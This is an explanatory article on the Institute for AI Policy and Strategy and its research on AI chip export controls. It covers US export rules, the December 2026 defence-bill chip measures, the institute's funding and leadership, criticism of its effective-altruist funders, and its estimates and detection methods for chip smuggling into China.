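# The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and its research on AI chip policy

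## AI chips, export controls and how US rules on them are made

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a US think tank that grew out of Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, in 2023. Its best-known work is on AI chips, the processors built to train and run large AI models. This work covers how many of these chips reach China illegally, how a government could check where they are, and which ones Chinese firms should be allowed to buy or rent. IAPS says that two bills in Congress and a White House plan reflect its research. To judge that claim, readers need to know why Washington chose to restrict chips, what an export control is, and who writes the rules.

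### Why governments look to chips

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200, are physical objects that must be manufactured, shipped and installed, whereas algorithms can be emailed abroad and engineers can take jobs in other countries. Developers need thousands of these chips to get enough computing power, or compute, for a large model. According to a 2026 article in The Hill that quotes the IAPS researcher Erich Grunewald, the physical stock of chips, servers and data centres limits compute.

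Officials can also count chips, which no government could do with ideas about how to train a model. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records that the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released that month. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

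The institute's argument centres on how few firms make AI chips. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay with figures from about 2025, compares compute to oil because both are valuable, scarce and concentrated in few hands, and can therefore be controlled. It puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 per cent. Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC of Taiwan makes them, along with roughly 90 per cent of the world's leading-edge logic chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The United States holds about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15 per cent, which the essay attributes partly to the cost of data centres and partly to US export controls. As an example of control, it cites the US oil embargo against Japan in 1941, and it notes that chip production is more concentrated today than oil production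 was then.

Critics of the controls pointed to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose V3 model matched GPT-4 in late 2024 at about a tenth of the training cost. They argued that withholding chips achieves little if better algorithms can make up for having fewer of them. IAPS answers that efficiency gains have never reduced demand for compute, because developers respond to cheaper training by building bigger models and serving more users. The essay also responds to John Villasenor, who wrote for the Brookings Institution that scarcity had pushed Chinese companies to invent more efficient methods. IAPS replies that if having fewer chips were an advantage, countries would be taxing chip imports rather than striking deals to get more.

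That is a good answer to half of Villasenor's argument, but the essay offers little on the other half, that China would sooner or later make its own leading-edge chips and then have both the hardware and the efficient methods. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) also raised the possibility that Chinese investment could eventually create a supply chain beyond US control. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note of December 2026, estimates how many times larger the US stock of compute will be in 2030 than all the compute Chinese firms can use. If Chinese chip production grows slowly, the ratio is 17 to 1 with strict enforcement of US controls and 5 to 1 under a more permissive policy. If Chinese production does well, the ratios are 5 to 1 and 3 to 1. On these estimates, controls make a difference in both cases, but a far smaller one if Chinese production does well,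 and critics say that controls help it do so by giving Huawei a protected home market.

IAPS claims that governments can control compute "meaningfully, albeit not perfectly". Two limits on that control recur throughout the institute's work. Smugglers can move chips across borders, and customers can use chips remotely by renting them over a network.

### How an export control works

An export control is a legal rule that bars goods or technology from leaving a country or requires permission to export them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, a 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how the system works.

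A server maker with an order for AI chips from a data centre in Malaysia starts by checking the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive goods, which gives each kind of item a code. BIS created codes for high-performance chips in October 2022. The code and the destination determine whether the seller needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for that particular export and may carry conditions. Since November 2026, exporting these chips to Malaysia has required a licence unless the buyer is an American company or has an American parent company.

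BIS then looks at the end user and the end use. An export needs a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List, a register of companies and institutions that BIS considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. Ownership matters as well as location, so for AI chips BIS treats the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company as a Chinese buyer. End-use rules restrict what anyone may do with the goods.

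The controls also apply after a chip is delivered. If the Malaysian data centre sells its servers to a firm in China, that sale is a re-export and needs BIS's permission, even though neither party is American. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Without this rule, the controls would have a large gap, because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan.

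The US can have jurisdiction over a chip in Malaysia without knowing what happens to it. Diversion is the movement of a legally exported chip to a buyer or country for which BIS did not license it; smuggling is deliberate diversion. BIS relies heavily on sellers to prevent both. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that under the November 2026 rule, a seller's duties depend on its "knowledge" of what the data centre will do with the chips. BIS therefore expects the seller to keep records of how the data centre checks its own customers, and to treat a refusal to share that information as a warning sign that it must resolve before shipping. Much of this is paperwork, and IAPS bases its technical proposals on the view that paperwork is a weak safeguard.

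### Four years of tightening and easing

The current policy dates from 7 October 2022, when BIS barred the sale of high-end AI chips to anyone operating in China. Nvidia responded with slightly slower models for its Chinese customers, and BIS later conceded that these were nearly as good for training AI. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on one of them, the H800. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to many more chips. It also restricted exports to other countries when the goods were "for an entity" headquartered in China. Lawyers were still disputing the meaning of that phrase three years later, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

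In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide tiered licensing scheme. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement, which took eighteen months to arrive. Meanwhile, the administration eased the controls further by agreeing in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a quarter of the revenue.

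It then reversed course. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts renting AI chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad, adds licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. Four days later, Commerce added seven South-East Asian companies to the Entity List.

### A rule, a plan or a bill

An outside proposal can become US policy by three main routes. The fastest is a BIS rule. BIS issued the November 2026 measure as an "interim final rule", which took effect on publication without a vote in Congress and gave the public until 19 January 2027 to comment. But an administration can drop a rule about as easily as it can adopt one, as happened with the Diffusion Rule. BIS must also stay within the powers Congress has given it, and lawyers disagree about the limits of those powers. WilmerHale's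 *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had backed a bill to extend its authority.

BIS does not necessarily write its own rules. BIS (2026) announced that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. Anyone who wants to know whose advice shaped that rule would have to look well beyond the Commerce Department.

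A White House plan or memorandum sets out what the president wants agencies to do, but it does not bind exporters until an agency acts on it. On the first day of his second term, for example, Trump ordered a search for loopholes in the existing export controls, but officials still had to find them and write rules to close them. The most important plan for IAPS's work is the AI Action Plan of July 2025. IAPS published its researchers' reactions after the White House released the plan, so those reactions are not evidence that IAPS influenced it.

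Legislation takes longest and is hardest to undo. Few bills are likely to pass on their own, so sponsors often try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defence law that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Each chamber prepares a version, negotiators settle on a common text, both chambers vote on it, and the president signs or vetoes it. A president could then block a chip provision only by vetoing the whole act. Darrell West of Brookings says in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants the defence money, so he will have to sign almost anything that comes with it.

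The protection applies only to provisions in the final text. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks tried to pass his Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips, as part of the NDAA. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the bill, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025.

### The package of December 2026

A year later, the House was first to pass its version of the new NDAA, on 22 July 2026. A Senate vote to open debate had failed on 14 July, after Democrats objected to the bill's funding level and to military action involving Iran, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with a Senate committee's draft.

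By 11 November the Senate version of the defense bill contained three chip measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. They were the Chip Security Act, on tracking exported chips; the AI Overwatch Act, on which chips China may obtain; and the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment. The White House had by then contributed wording to the AI Overwatch Act and given technical comments on the Match Act, but had endorsed neither.

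On 4 December Eastland reported for Bloomberg that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach all three bills to the final NDAA, and that Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval they needed the day before. Her anonymous sources said that the bills had changed very little. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), relaying Politico, confirms Scott's support, but the claim that his was the last approval needed rests on Eastland's sources. As of 4 December negotiators had not published the final text, which her sources expected within days, and neither chamber had voted on it. Party leaders were also reportedly considering merging the NDAA with a government funding bill.

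The November 2026 election and scrutiny of Nvidia's export compliance, neither of which had anything to do with think-tank research, help explain the speed of all this. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The Business Times opinion piece *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that this gave Republican leaders a reason to legislate on their own terms before January. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and members of both parties wanted to know why Commerce had been slow to act. On 1 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law. Rhodium Group also points to longer-running pressure from Anthropic, the developer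 of the Claude models, and many China hawks, who were arguing that the United States had only a limited time to use its lead in compute.

### Four checks on influence

Elections and investigations can explain why a bill moves in a particular month. They say much less about where its contents came from, and that is where a research institute might have left a mark. The appearance of a recommendation in a bill, rule or official plan is its uptake, whether or not the recommender caused it. Getting from uptake to influence takes more evidence, and four questions help to sort it:

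1. Did the institute publish the proposal before the official text appeared?
2. Does the official text match the proposal in its details, or only in its general aim?
3. Did an official name the institute as a source?
4. Who else was proposing the same thing?

Dates can rule out a claim of influence but can't establish one, since advice often comes before a decision without anyone in government having read it. A match in the details is stronger evidence. Many people could have told Congress to act on smuggling, but an unusual mechanism or a specific number that appears in both the advice and the decision probably has a traceable origin. Acknowledgement by an official is the most direct evidence of the four, but its absence proves little because press releases rarely cite their sources. BIS's announcement of the November rule, for example, credits two arms of government and no outside organisation.

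When an institute describes its own influence, the question it most easily forgets is whether others proposed the same idea. The general case for governing AI through chips, for example, is not IAPS's alone. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, published a paper on computing power and AI governance in February 2024, before the institute's essay on compute as a strategic resource. If a bill contains only that general idea, IAPS deserves at most part of the credit.

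## The institute: origins, money, leadership and ways of working

IAPS began as a team inside Rethink Priorities, which Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford ran together from 2018 and built up from a two-person research group. Rethink Priorities advises foundations and charities on where their money would do the most good. That question comes from effective altruism, a movement that took shape in Oxford and Silicon Valley and at first worked mainly on global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare. Many of its members later believed that very powerful AI could threaten humanity's long-term future. The older causes still took a large share of Rethink Priorities' resources when IAPS started. In 2023, 29 per cent went to animal welfare and 23 per cent to AI, according to Rethink Priorities (2023).

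### From research team to think tank

IAPS began as Rethink Priorities' AI Governance and Strategy team, co-led by Michael Aird and Amanda El-Dakhakhni, according to the notes to an interview with Aird on Podchaser. In June 2023 the team had 11 staff, who worked in groups of one to three on compute governance, China, US regulation and the safety practices of AI companies. Two were already working on the subjects IAPS later became known for. Erich Grunewald was looking into the smuggling of AI chips into China, and Onni Aarne was studying hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of a chip or its firmware that help check or enforce a rule about its use.

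The new name came into use in the autumn of 2023. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, published by the news site Semafor on 20 October, Matsakis (2023) reported that IAPS had begun publishing research in late September. The October report on chip smuggling carries the institute's name, and in November Rethink Priorities listed the launch among its main developments of the year. Some directories give 2024 as the founding year, possibly counting from January 2024, the date of the first large grant to IAPS under its own name. By then it had been publishing for about three months.

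IAPS's launch statement, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, describes three teams. The AI regulation team worked on US standards, regulations and legislation. It asked how the government should set up and run an agency to regulate advanced AI, and looked for lessons in the regulation of other sectors. The compute governance team studied the effects of existing US export controls and which changes to the rules or their enforcement might be feasible. The international governance and China team covered possible international arrangements for frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), relations between China and the West, and developments inside China.

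Later, the same statement refers to "the above four areas". The missing fourth is probably lab governance, the work on AI companies' own safety practices. Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, a copy of the parent body's tax filing for 2023, still lists lab governance among the institute's four main workstreams. The institute's publications that year included advice on what a developer should do after discovering a danger in a model it has already released.

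### How the mission changed

At its launch in 2023, IAPS described its mission solely as reducing risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI systems. By November 2026, its home page, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, said that the institute's work helps policymakers and industry leaders to "protect innovation" while they deal with large risks and opportunities where AI meets national security and geopolitics. The page also warned of "adversaries who may misuse AI".

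The return of Donald Trump, whose administration talked much more about winning the AI race than about regulating AI, may explain part of this, but some of it came earlier. Jenny Marron, a former national-security official, joined IAPS in October 2024, while Joe Biden was still president. In *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Welcomes Jennifer Marron*, IAPS's announcement of her hiring, Wildeford already named innovation and American competitiveness as goals, alongside safety and security.

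The change in the chip work was mostly in the wording. The home page now lists technical ways of enforcing US export controls, hardware-enabled mechanisms, and information and supply-chain security under "compute policy". The emphasis has moved from measuring what the controls achieve to making them work, but Grunewald and Aarne had started on both smuggling and hardware before the institute had a name. The team was also already using the language of national security in 2023, when it was writing a paper with CNAS on using features of chips to manage national-security risks.

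The regulation team's work changed in substance. The team once studied what a federal AI agency should look like, but none of the focus areas on the 2026 home page is about designing a regulator. IAPS has replaced its AI regulation area with one called frontier security, which covers the effect of autonomous systems on cyber attack and defence, research into making AI dependable in high-stakes uses, and preparation for AI-powered threats to public safety. This is still policy work, and some of it could lead to legislation, but it is mostly about how the government can defend the country against particular threats.

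IAPS's focus in international strategy has partly changed. Its launch statement referred to "China-West relations", whereas its home page refers to US–China competition and its consequences for global stability. IAPS has kept some of its interest in cooperation. It still follows the AI safety institutes that governments have set up to test advanced models, and in 2025 it published a study of China's AI Safety and Development Association.

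By 2025 much of Washington was talking about AI in terms of security, innovation and competition with China, so shared vocabulary between a bill and an IAPS memo is very weak evidence of influence.

### Legal status and money

IAPS is a fiscally sponsored project rather than a separate legal charity. An established charity provides its legal status, accounts and oversight. In April 2026 IAPS's *Governance* page still named Rethink Priorities as the sponsor. Rethink Priorities runs the institute's operations, and its board of directors has the final say over IAPS. For a time Wildeford was both co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities and Chief Advisory Executive of IAPS. Rethink Priorities later announced that he had stepped down as co-chief executive and that Davis had become sole chief executive.

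Sponsorship saves a young organisation a lot of administrative work. It also means less information is public, because a sponsored project normally files no tax return of its own. The parent body's filing for 2023 contains one long paragraph about IAPS and one figure for it, spending of $1.5 million.

Most of the institute's known funding comes from Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In 2022, before IAPS existed, Open Philanthropy gave Rethink Priorities $2.7 million to study AI governance, according to Matsakis. In January 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a first grant to the institute itself, of $2,916,898, for salaries, running costs and researcher development. A second grant, of $828,049, followed in April 2024 for the same purposes.

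The third grant was far larger. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025), a record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists $11,510,081 over two years, awarded in April 2025. That is about $5.8 million a year, nearly four times what Rethink Priorities reported spending on IAPS in 2023. The money is for general support, so IAPS can decide which projects to spend it on. If the two years began on the award date, the grant will end in about April 2027.

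A smaller sum came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's grants database entry, *General support of The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, lists $272,000 for 2025 plus up to $300,000 in matching money, with Rethink Priorities as the receiving charity. Even if IAPS received all of this money, Open Philanthropy supplied about 96 per cent of the $15.8 million from these four grants. IAPS also takes donations from individuals, so Open Philanthropy's share of its total income may be somewhat lower.

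The institute accepts no money from for-profit organisations, nor any that it believes might compromise its intellectual independence. The first rule matters in chip policy because Nvidia wants to sell more chips, cloud companies want to rent them out, and some AI developers would like their Chinese competitors to have fewer. The rule prevents IAPS from being funded by companies whose profits depend on the regulations it writes about.

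### New leaders from national security

El-Dakhakhni, who had led the original team with Aird, stayed at IAPS. Aird went to a centre for AI and security at RAND, a large policy research organisation, and now leads AI grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy. Longview's *Michael Aird* profile calls him a co-founder and adviser of IAPS.

Marron, by contrast, had served on the White House National Security Council and in the State Department, where she led teams working on conflict and the causes of global instability. IAPS first hired her as Director of Policy and Engagement, then made her Executive Director in the second half of 2025. IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron* announces several other changes made at the same time. Wildeford became Chief Strategy Officer, responsible for long-term direction and research priorities. El-Dakhakhni became the director in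 charge of compute policy, "with an increasing focus on policy engagement". Zoe Williams took over daily operations, and Renan Araujo took over the talent and events programmes.

By June 2026 IAPS had also appointed Leigh Nolan as Policy Director. She had spent 14 years in national-security posts at the White House, the Defense Department and the State Department. According to IAPS's *Leigh Nolan Appointed as Policy Director*, her last position was Deputy Assistant Secretary for Defense Continuity and Mission Assurance. Her duties at IAPS include building relationships across government and industry.

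Neither woman's announcement mentions work on semiconductors or export licensing, or a job at BIS. IAPS already employed people who understood chips, but its researchers were less likely to know how a proposal moves through the National Security Council or the Pentagon, and who has to agree to it. That knowledge has become more useful for chip policy, since BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November 2026 rule.

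The appointments suggest that IAPS wanted its research to reach officials in a form they could use. They also fit the change in its mission statement, although it is hard to tell which came first. A job announcement can't show whether the new leaders changed any official's mind.

### What IAPS produces, and for whom

IAPS publishes long reports, issue briefs and short memos for different readers. The long reports give specialists, such as BIS analysts, the evidence and methods they need to check an estimate. Each issue brief covers a single bill, which suits congressional staff who may have only an hour to prepare for a vote. The memos are for officials who want a list of actions. One of them, *How to Secure Advanced U.S. Chips*, sets out steps the government could take immediately to close gaps in the export controls and their enforcement.

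IAPS responds to the news with blog posts and quick commentary, such as its reactions to the AI Action Plan. It held an expert panel the day after the plan came out. Its staff also give interviews. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* links to one that Aarne gave to *Federal Drive*, a Federal News Network programme, about protecting AI chips from theft and misuse.

CNAS, an older Washington think tank with a strong reputation in defence policy, published some of the most important chip papers. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, describes how security features on chips could reduce national-security risks from advanced AI. CNAS published it in collaboration with IAPS, and did the same with a later working paper on countering chip smuggling, which IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists among the institute's related work.

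This was partly deliberate. In mid-2023 the team planned to advise think tanks and other contacts that already had the connections and credibility to influence policy directly. The CNAS partnership also brought invitations. Impala's copy of the tax filing mentions briefings on the smuggling and chip-security research at round tables that CNAS co-hosted. It says that senior US policymakers responded well, but this is the organisation's own account and names none of them. A joint paper makes it easier to reach officials but harder to work out afterwards who deserves the credit. If a senator's staff took an idea from *Secure, Governable Chips*, they might reasonably remember it as a CNAS idea.

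IAPS's private work also makes its influence harder to trace. IAPS has said since its launch that it does "both public and nonpublic work", including briefings on questions that decision-makers need answered quickly. Rethink Priorities wrote in 2023 that a little over half of its research on all subjects was not public, because clients wanted confidentiality or staff had no time to publish it. IAPS has not published a comparable figure.

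An unpublished memo could have shaped a bill without leaving a public record, so comparing the dates of published papers with the dates of bills could understate the institute's influence. But private work can't count as evidence of influence unless somebody releases it or an official confirms having used it.

IAPS's review of 2025 is its fullest public account of what it thinks it has achieved (IAPS, 2025). It consists of a letter from Marron to "Dear Friends", a list of highlights and a request for donations. It reports eight major publications, more than 40 media features, ten new staff and results from the fellowship. Wildeford also appeared on *The Daily Show*, a television comedy programme, to discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

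IAPS also published much research on subjects other than chips. Of the seven research projects the review highlights, only one is about chip smuggling. The others include a guide to governing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), a plan to give cyber defenders better access than attackers to powerful AI tools, and a study of shortages of AI security experts in the federal government. However, both bills that IAPS says it influenced are about chips.

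The review is useful but limited evidence. It puts the claims on record and ties them to specific proposals, location verification and a BIS whistleblower programme, so they can be tested. It doesn't quote the bills alongside the research, name an official who used it, or discuss other groups that made similar proposals. IAPS also doesn't mention the $11.5 million grant it had received that April, which must have paid for much of the growth the review celebrates. These omissions aren't unusual in a letter to donors, but they are a good reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

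### The dispute over its funders

Critics began asking about IAPS's funding almost as soon as it started publishing. Matsakis described it as one of several well-funded new think tanks, most of them linked to effective altruism. In her view, these groups belong to one ideological tradition, whose main concern is that AI might displace humans as the most powerful beings on Earth. She thought there were good arguments against making that the primary focus of AI policy, and that lawmakers needed to hear from people outside this circle. She reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that IAPS was coordinating with CNAS, which had also received Open Philanthropy money. Neither organisation answered her request for comment.

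Other critics have attacked the wider network. Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It warned that their focus on catastrophe could draw attention away from other worries about AI and benefit leading companies with ties to the network. From the left, Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, published in 2023 a few months before IAPS appeared, attacked longtermists for their part in US policy towards China. Longtermists hold that protecting the far future is among the most important moral tasks.

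The criticism from the right has been louder. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to Trump, wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had used $1 billion from effective altruist billionaires to manufacture public distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he based this on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has spent years mapping the think tanks and non-profits that warn of AI catastrophe. Nathan Leamer, the head of a campaign group called Build American AI, accused the same circles of ignoring the danger that the United States would fall behind. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes both him and a report in which the Bull Moose Project says that a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion. That total is a poor measure of spending on AI advocacy, because Coefficient Giving has given far more to global health than to AI.

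The critics are partly right. It is reasonable to say that people who fear an AI catastrophe have paid for a good deal of chip-policy research and see the controls as helping their cause. The Institute for Security and Technology announced a project on enforcing chip export controls with support from Open Philanthropy (IST 2025), which has also funded IAPS and CNAS. At least three think tanks working on the subject have therefore received its money. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who posts as lukeprog, has cited the chip controls as arguably an example of concrete progress on worst-case AI risks. He credits such progress to dozens of people who worked for years, mostly behind the scenes.

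It also makes independent support for an idea harder to identify. Three think tanks that recommend the same measure may have reached that conclusion separately, or they may have worked from the same papers and talked to the same people. In the second case, their agreement is weaker evidence for the measure than it seems.

Sacks's stronger claim, that the concern is manufactured, doesn't follow from this. Many politicians want to keep advanced chips out of China for military and economic reasons. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, presented his Gain AI Act as an "America First" measure, while Nvidia tried to portray such rules as the work of AI doomers. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Banks's office had hosted a fellow from the Horizon Institute, the non-profit in the title, before it drafted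 the bill. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped to shape it. A person close to Horizon said that its fellows held a wide range of views on export controls, and that some were sceptical of effective altruism. Like a think tank's claim that its report came out before a bill, the critics' evidence shows only that influence was possible.

Opponents of the controls have wealthy backers too. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* reports that the Midas Project, an AI safety watchdog, found more than 80 right-wing influencers who had probably taken money to promote articles, some of which defended chip sales to China or attacked "doomers". One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, Leamer's group, which is connected to a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor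 Marc Andreessen. Other campaigns were connected to a group linked to Sacks. The investigation found no conclusive link to Nvidia itself.

IAPS's funding policy is its closest thing to a public reply. The institute takes no corporate money and regards independence as a core value. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who suspects it of working for a chip company or an AI developer, but a weaker one to Matsakis, who complained about an outlook shared by philanthropic funders and the groups they support. Open Philanthropy's money could matter even if nobody there dictated a conclusion, because a funder can choose researchers who already share its concerns. General support gives IAPS freedom over individual projects, but the institute relies so heavily on one donor that it would be in trouble if that donor lost interest.

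How much this should affect a reader's view of the chip research depends on the claim. A Brookings article argues that the Trump administration may be right to loosen the controls if superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is not imminent. On that view, much of the argument for strict limits on what China may buy depends on the belief, common among effective altruists, that superintelligence is imminent. That belief matters much less to an estimate of how many chips smugglers have moved, or to a test of whether a chip can report its location. Someone who expects no superintelligence this century could still want to know whether an existing export rule works.

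## Estimating how many AI chips are smuggled into China

Nobody keeps a count of the AI chips smuggled into China, and *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) describes three obstacles to making one. Chip companies are best placed to count them but have little reason to try. US law imposes criminal penalties on exporters only for wilful violations, so a company may be safer knowing less about where its products end up. BIS had only six export control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia, and it reportedly can't investigate freely inside China. Independent researchers uncovered chip smuggling to Russia using military equipment that Ukrainian soldiers had collected, but nobody is gathering similar evidence in China.

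Some published figures include chips that were imported legally. In June 2023 CNAS's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023) repeated a report that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, pointed out about a similar figure for Nvidia's A100 that Chinese buyers had imported most of those chips legally before the controls began. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* repeats a much larger claim, that more than a million deliberately slowed Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. But Nvidia made its slowed chips for legal sale in China, and Grunewald and Fist cite a Reuters report that the company shipped a million of one such model, the H20, in 2024 alone. The CSIS figure may therefore include many legal sales.

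IAPS researchers estimated only the number of smuggled chips. They published a forecast in 2023 and, in mid-2025, an estimate for 2024 that is about 25 times the forecast.

### The forecast of October 2023

When Grunewald and Aird published their report on 4 October 2023, they thought the trade was still small. They guessed that a few hundred chips would be smuggled that year, with a 95 per cent chance that the number was between 25 and 5,000. Chinese companies could still legally buy Nvidia's A800 and H800, which were only slightly slower than the banned chips, so few of them needed smuggled ones.

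The authors were more worried about 2025. They defined large-scale smuggling as more than 25,000 top-end chips a year. By one estimate, OpenAI used about that many A100s to train GPT-4. They then asked how many chips "China-linked actors", meaning people working for the Chinese state or tolerated by it, could obtain if they aimed for large quantities and the United States did nothing new to stop them. The authors said that this conditional forecast was higher than their best guess about what would happen.

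To judge whether smuggling on that scale was feasible, they looked separately at buying the chips abroad and moving them into China. They thought buying was harder, because so few companies make advanced AI chips and Nvidia was very likely to vet its customers. They considered the second-hand market too small and theft too risky, which left purchases under false pretences. They rated 16 countries as possible transit points, using trade data, measures of corruption, each country's relations with China and conversations with export-enforcement experts. They settled on ten: India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. They labelled the feasibility ratings "roughly guessed" in the report's table.

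They modelled two ways of buying chips to smuggle. On the shell-company route, many firms that exist only on paper place small orders with distributors. On the cloud-front route, a few real cloud companies buy in bulk from Nvidia or from server makers, keep some of the chips to serve customers, and send the rest to China.

For the cloud-front route, the authors assumed two companies, each buying 8,000 chips a year and diverting 80 per cent of them, with 2 per cent lost on the way. That comes to about 12,500 chips a year. Because each input had a wide range, they also ran a simulation, which gave a median of 14,000 and a range from 900 to 210,000.

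The estimate for the shell-company route starts with the 21 Nvidia distributors in the ten countries and assumes that their number would grow by a factor of 1.7. It gives each distributor a 60 per cent chance of selling to a shell company at any given time, and assumes three such customers per distributor, each buying 100 chips a year. These central values multiply to about 6,400 chips, but the simulation's published median is only 1,500, with a range from 10 to 190,000.

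Grunewald and Aird's overall forecast for 2025 was 5,500 chips, with a 95 per cent range from 150 to 200,000 and a 20 per cent chance of more than 25,000. They put the total well below their estimate for the cloud-front route, partly because of a "general sense" that large-scale smuggling is harder than it looks. This is a reasonable basis for lowering an estimate, but another researcher could have lowered it half or twice as much. The only earlier estimate they knew of, by a researcher named Pollack, had a median of 50 A100s a year.

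They also worked out that covering the smugglers' expenses would add about 3 per cent to the price of a chip on the cloud-front route and 25 per cent on the shell-company route. Neither increase would deter a company that badly wanted the chips.

### The follow-up with CNAS, and a way to measure instead of guess

Three weeks later a shorter paper, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), presented the argument to a Washington audience. Tim Fist of CNAS led it and Grunewald was a co-author, according to IAPS's notice of the same name. The paper estimated that "thousands to tens of thousands" of chips could be smuggled a year. In 2025 its authors said it had given a 50 per cent chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if there was a concerted effort. That figure is more than double the IAPS forecast for 2025, though the two papers appeared in the same month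 and drew on the same research, which suggests that neither number is firm.

The authors also wanted to limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year. They said the United States could tolerate that many because a leading AI developer needed thousands or tens of thousands to train a top model.

Their most original idea was a way of finding out whether large-scale smuggling was happening. BIS would keep a registry of exported AI chips and their owners, pick some at random, and require the owners to produce them at short notice. Suppose smugglers have taken N chips out of a total stock of S. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is still where it should be is 1 − N/S, and the chance that n chosen chips are all in place is (1 − N/S) multiplied by itself n times. To be confident to a level p that an inspection would expose the smuggling, BIS would need

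n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

inspections. With a million chips abroad, 10,000 of them smuggled, and a required confidence of 90 per cent, n is 229. Repeating the exercise every six months would take about 460 inspections a year. The authors put the cost of a full programme, with room for far more inspections than that, at about $11 million a year.

The sample is small because inspectors only need it to detect a serious problem, and they can't find most of the missing chips this way. The method also depends on a complete registry, since inspectors can't select a chip that was never registered. Still, officials would have learned more from a few hundred checks than from any simulation built on press reports.

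### What happened in 2024

Grunewald and Aird had expected large-scale smuggling to begin only with Nvidia's next generation of chips, when the gap between legal and banned products would widen. But BIS widened the gap in the same month both papers appeared, by extending its controls to the A800 and H800.

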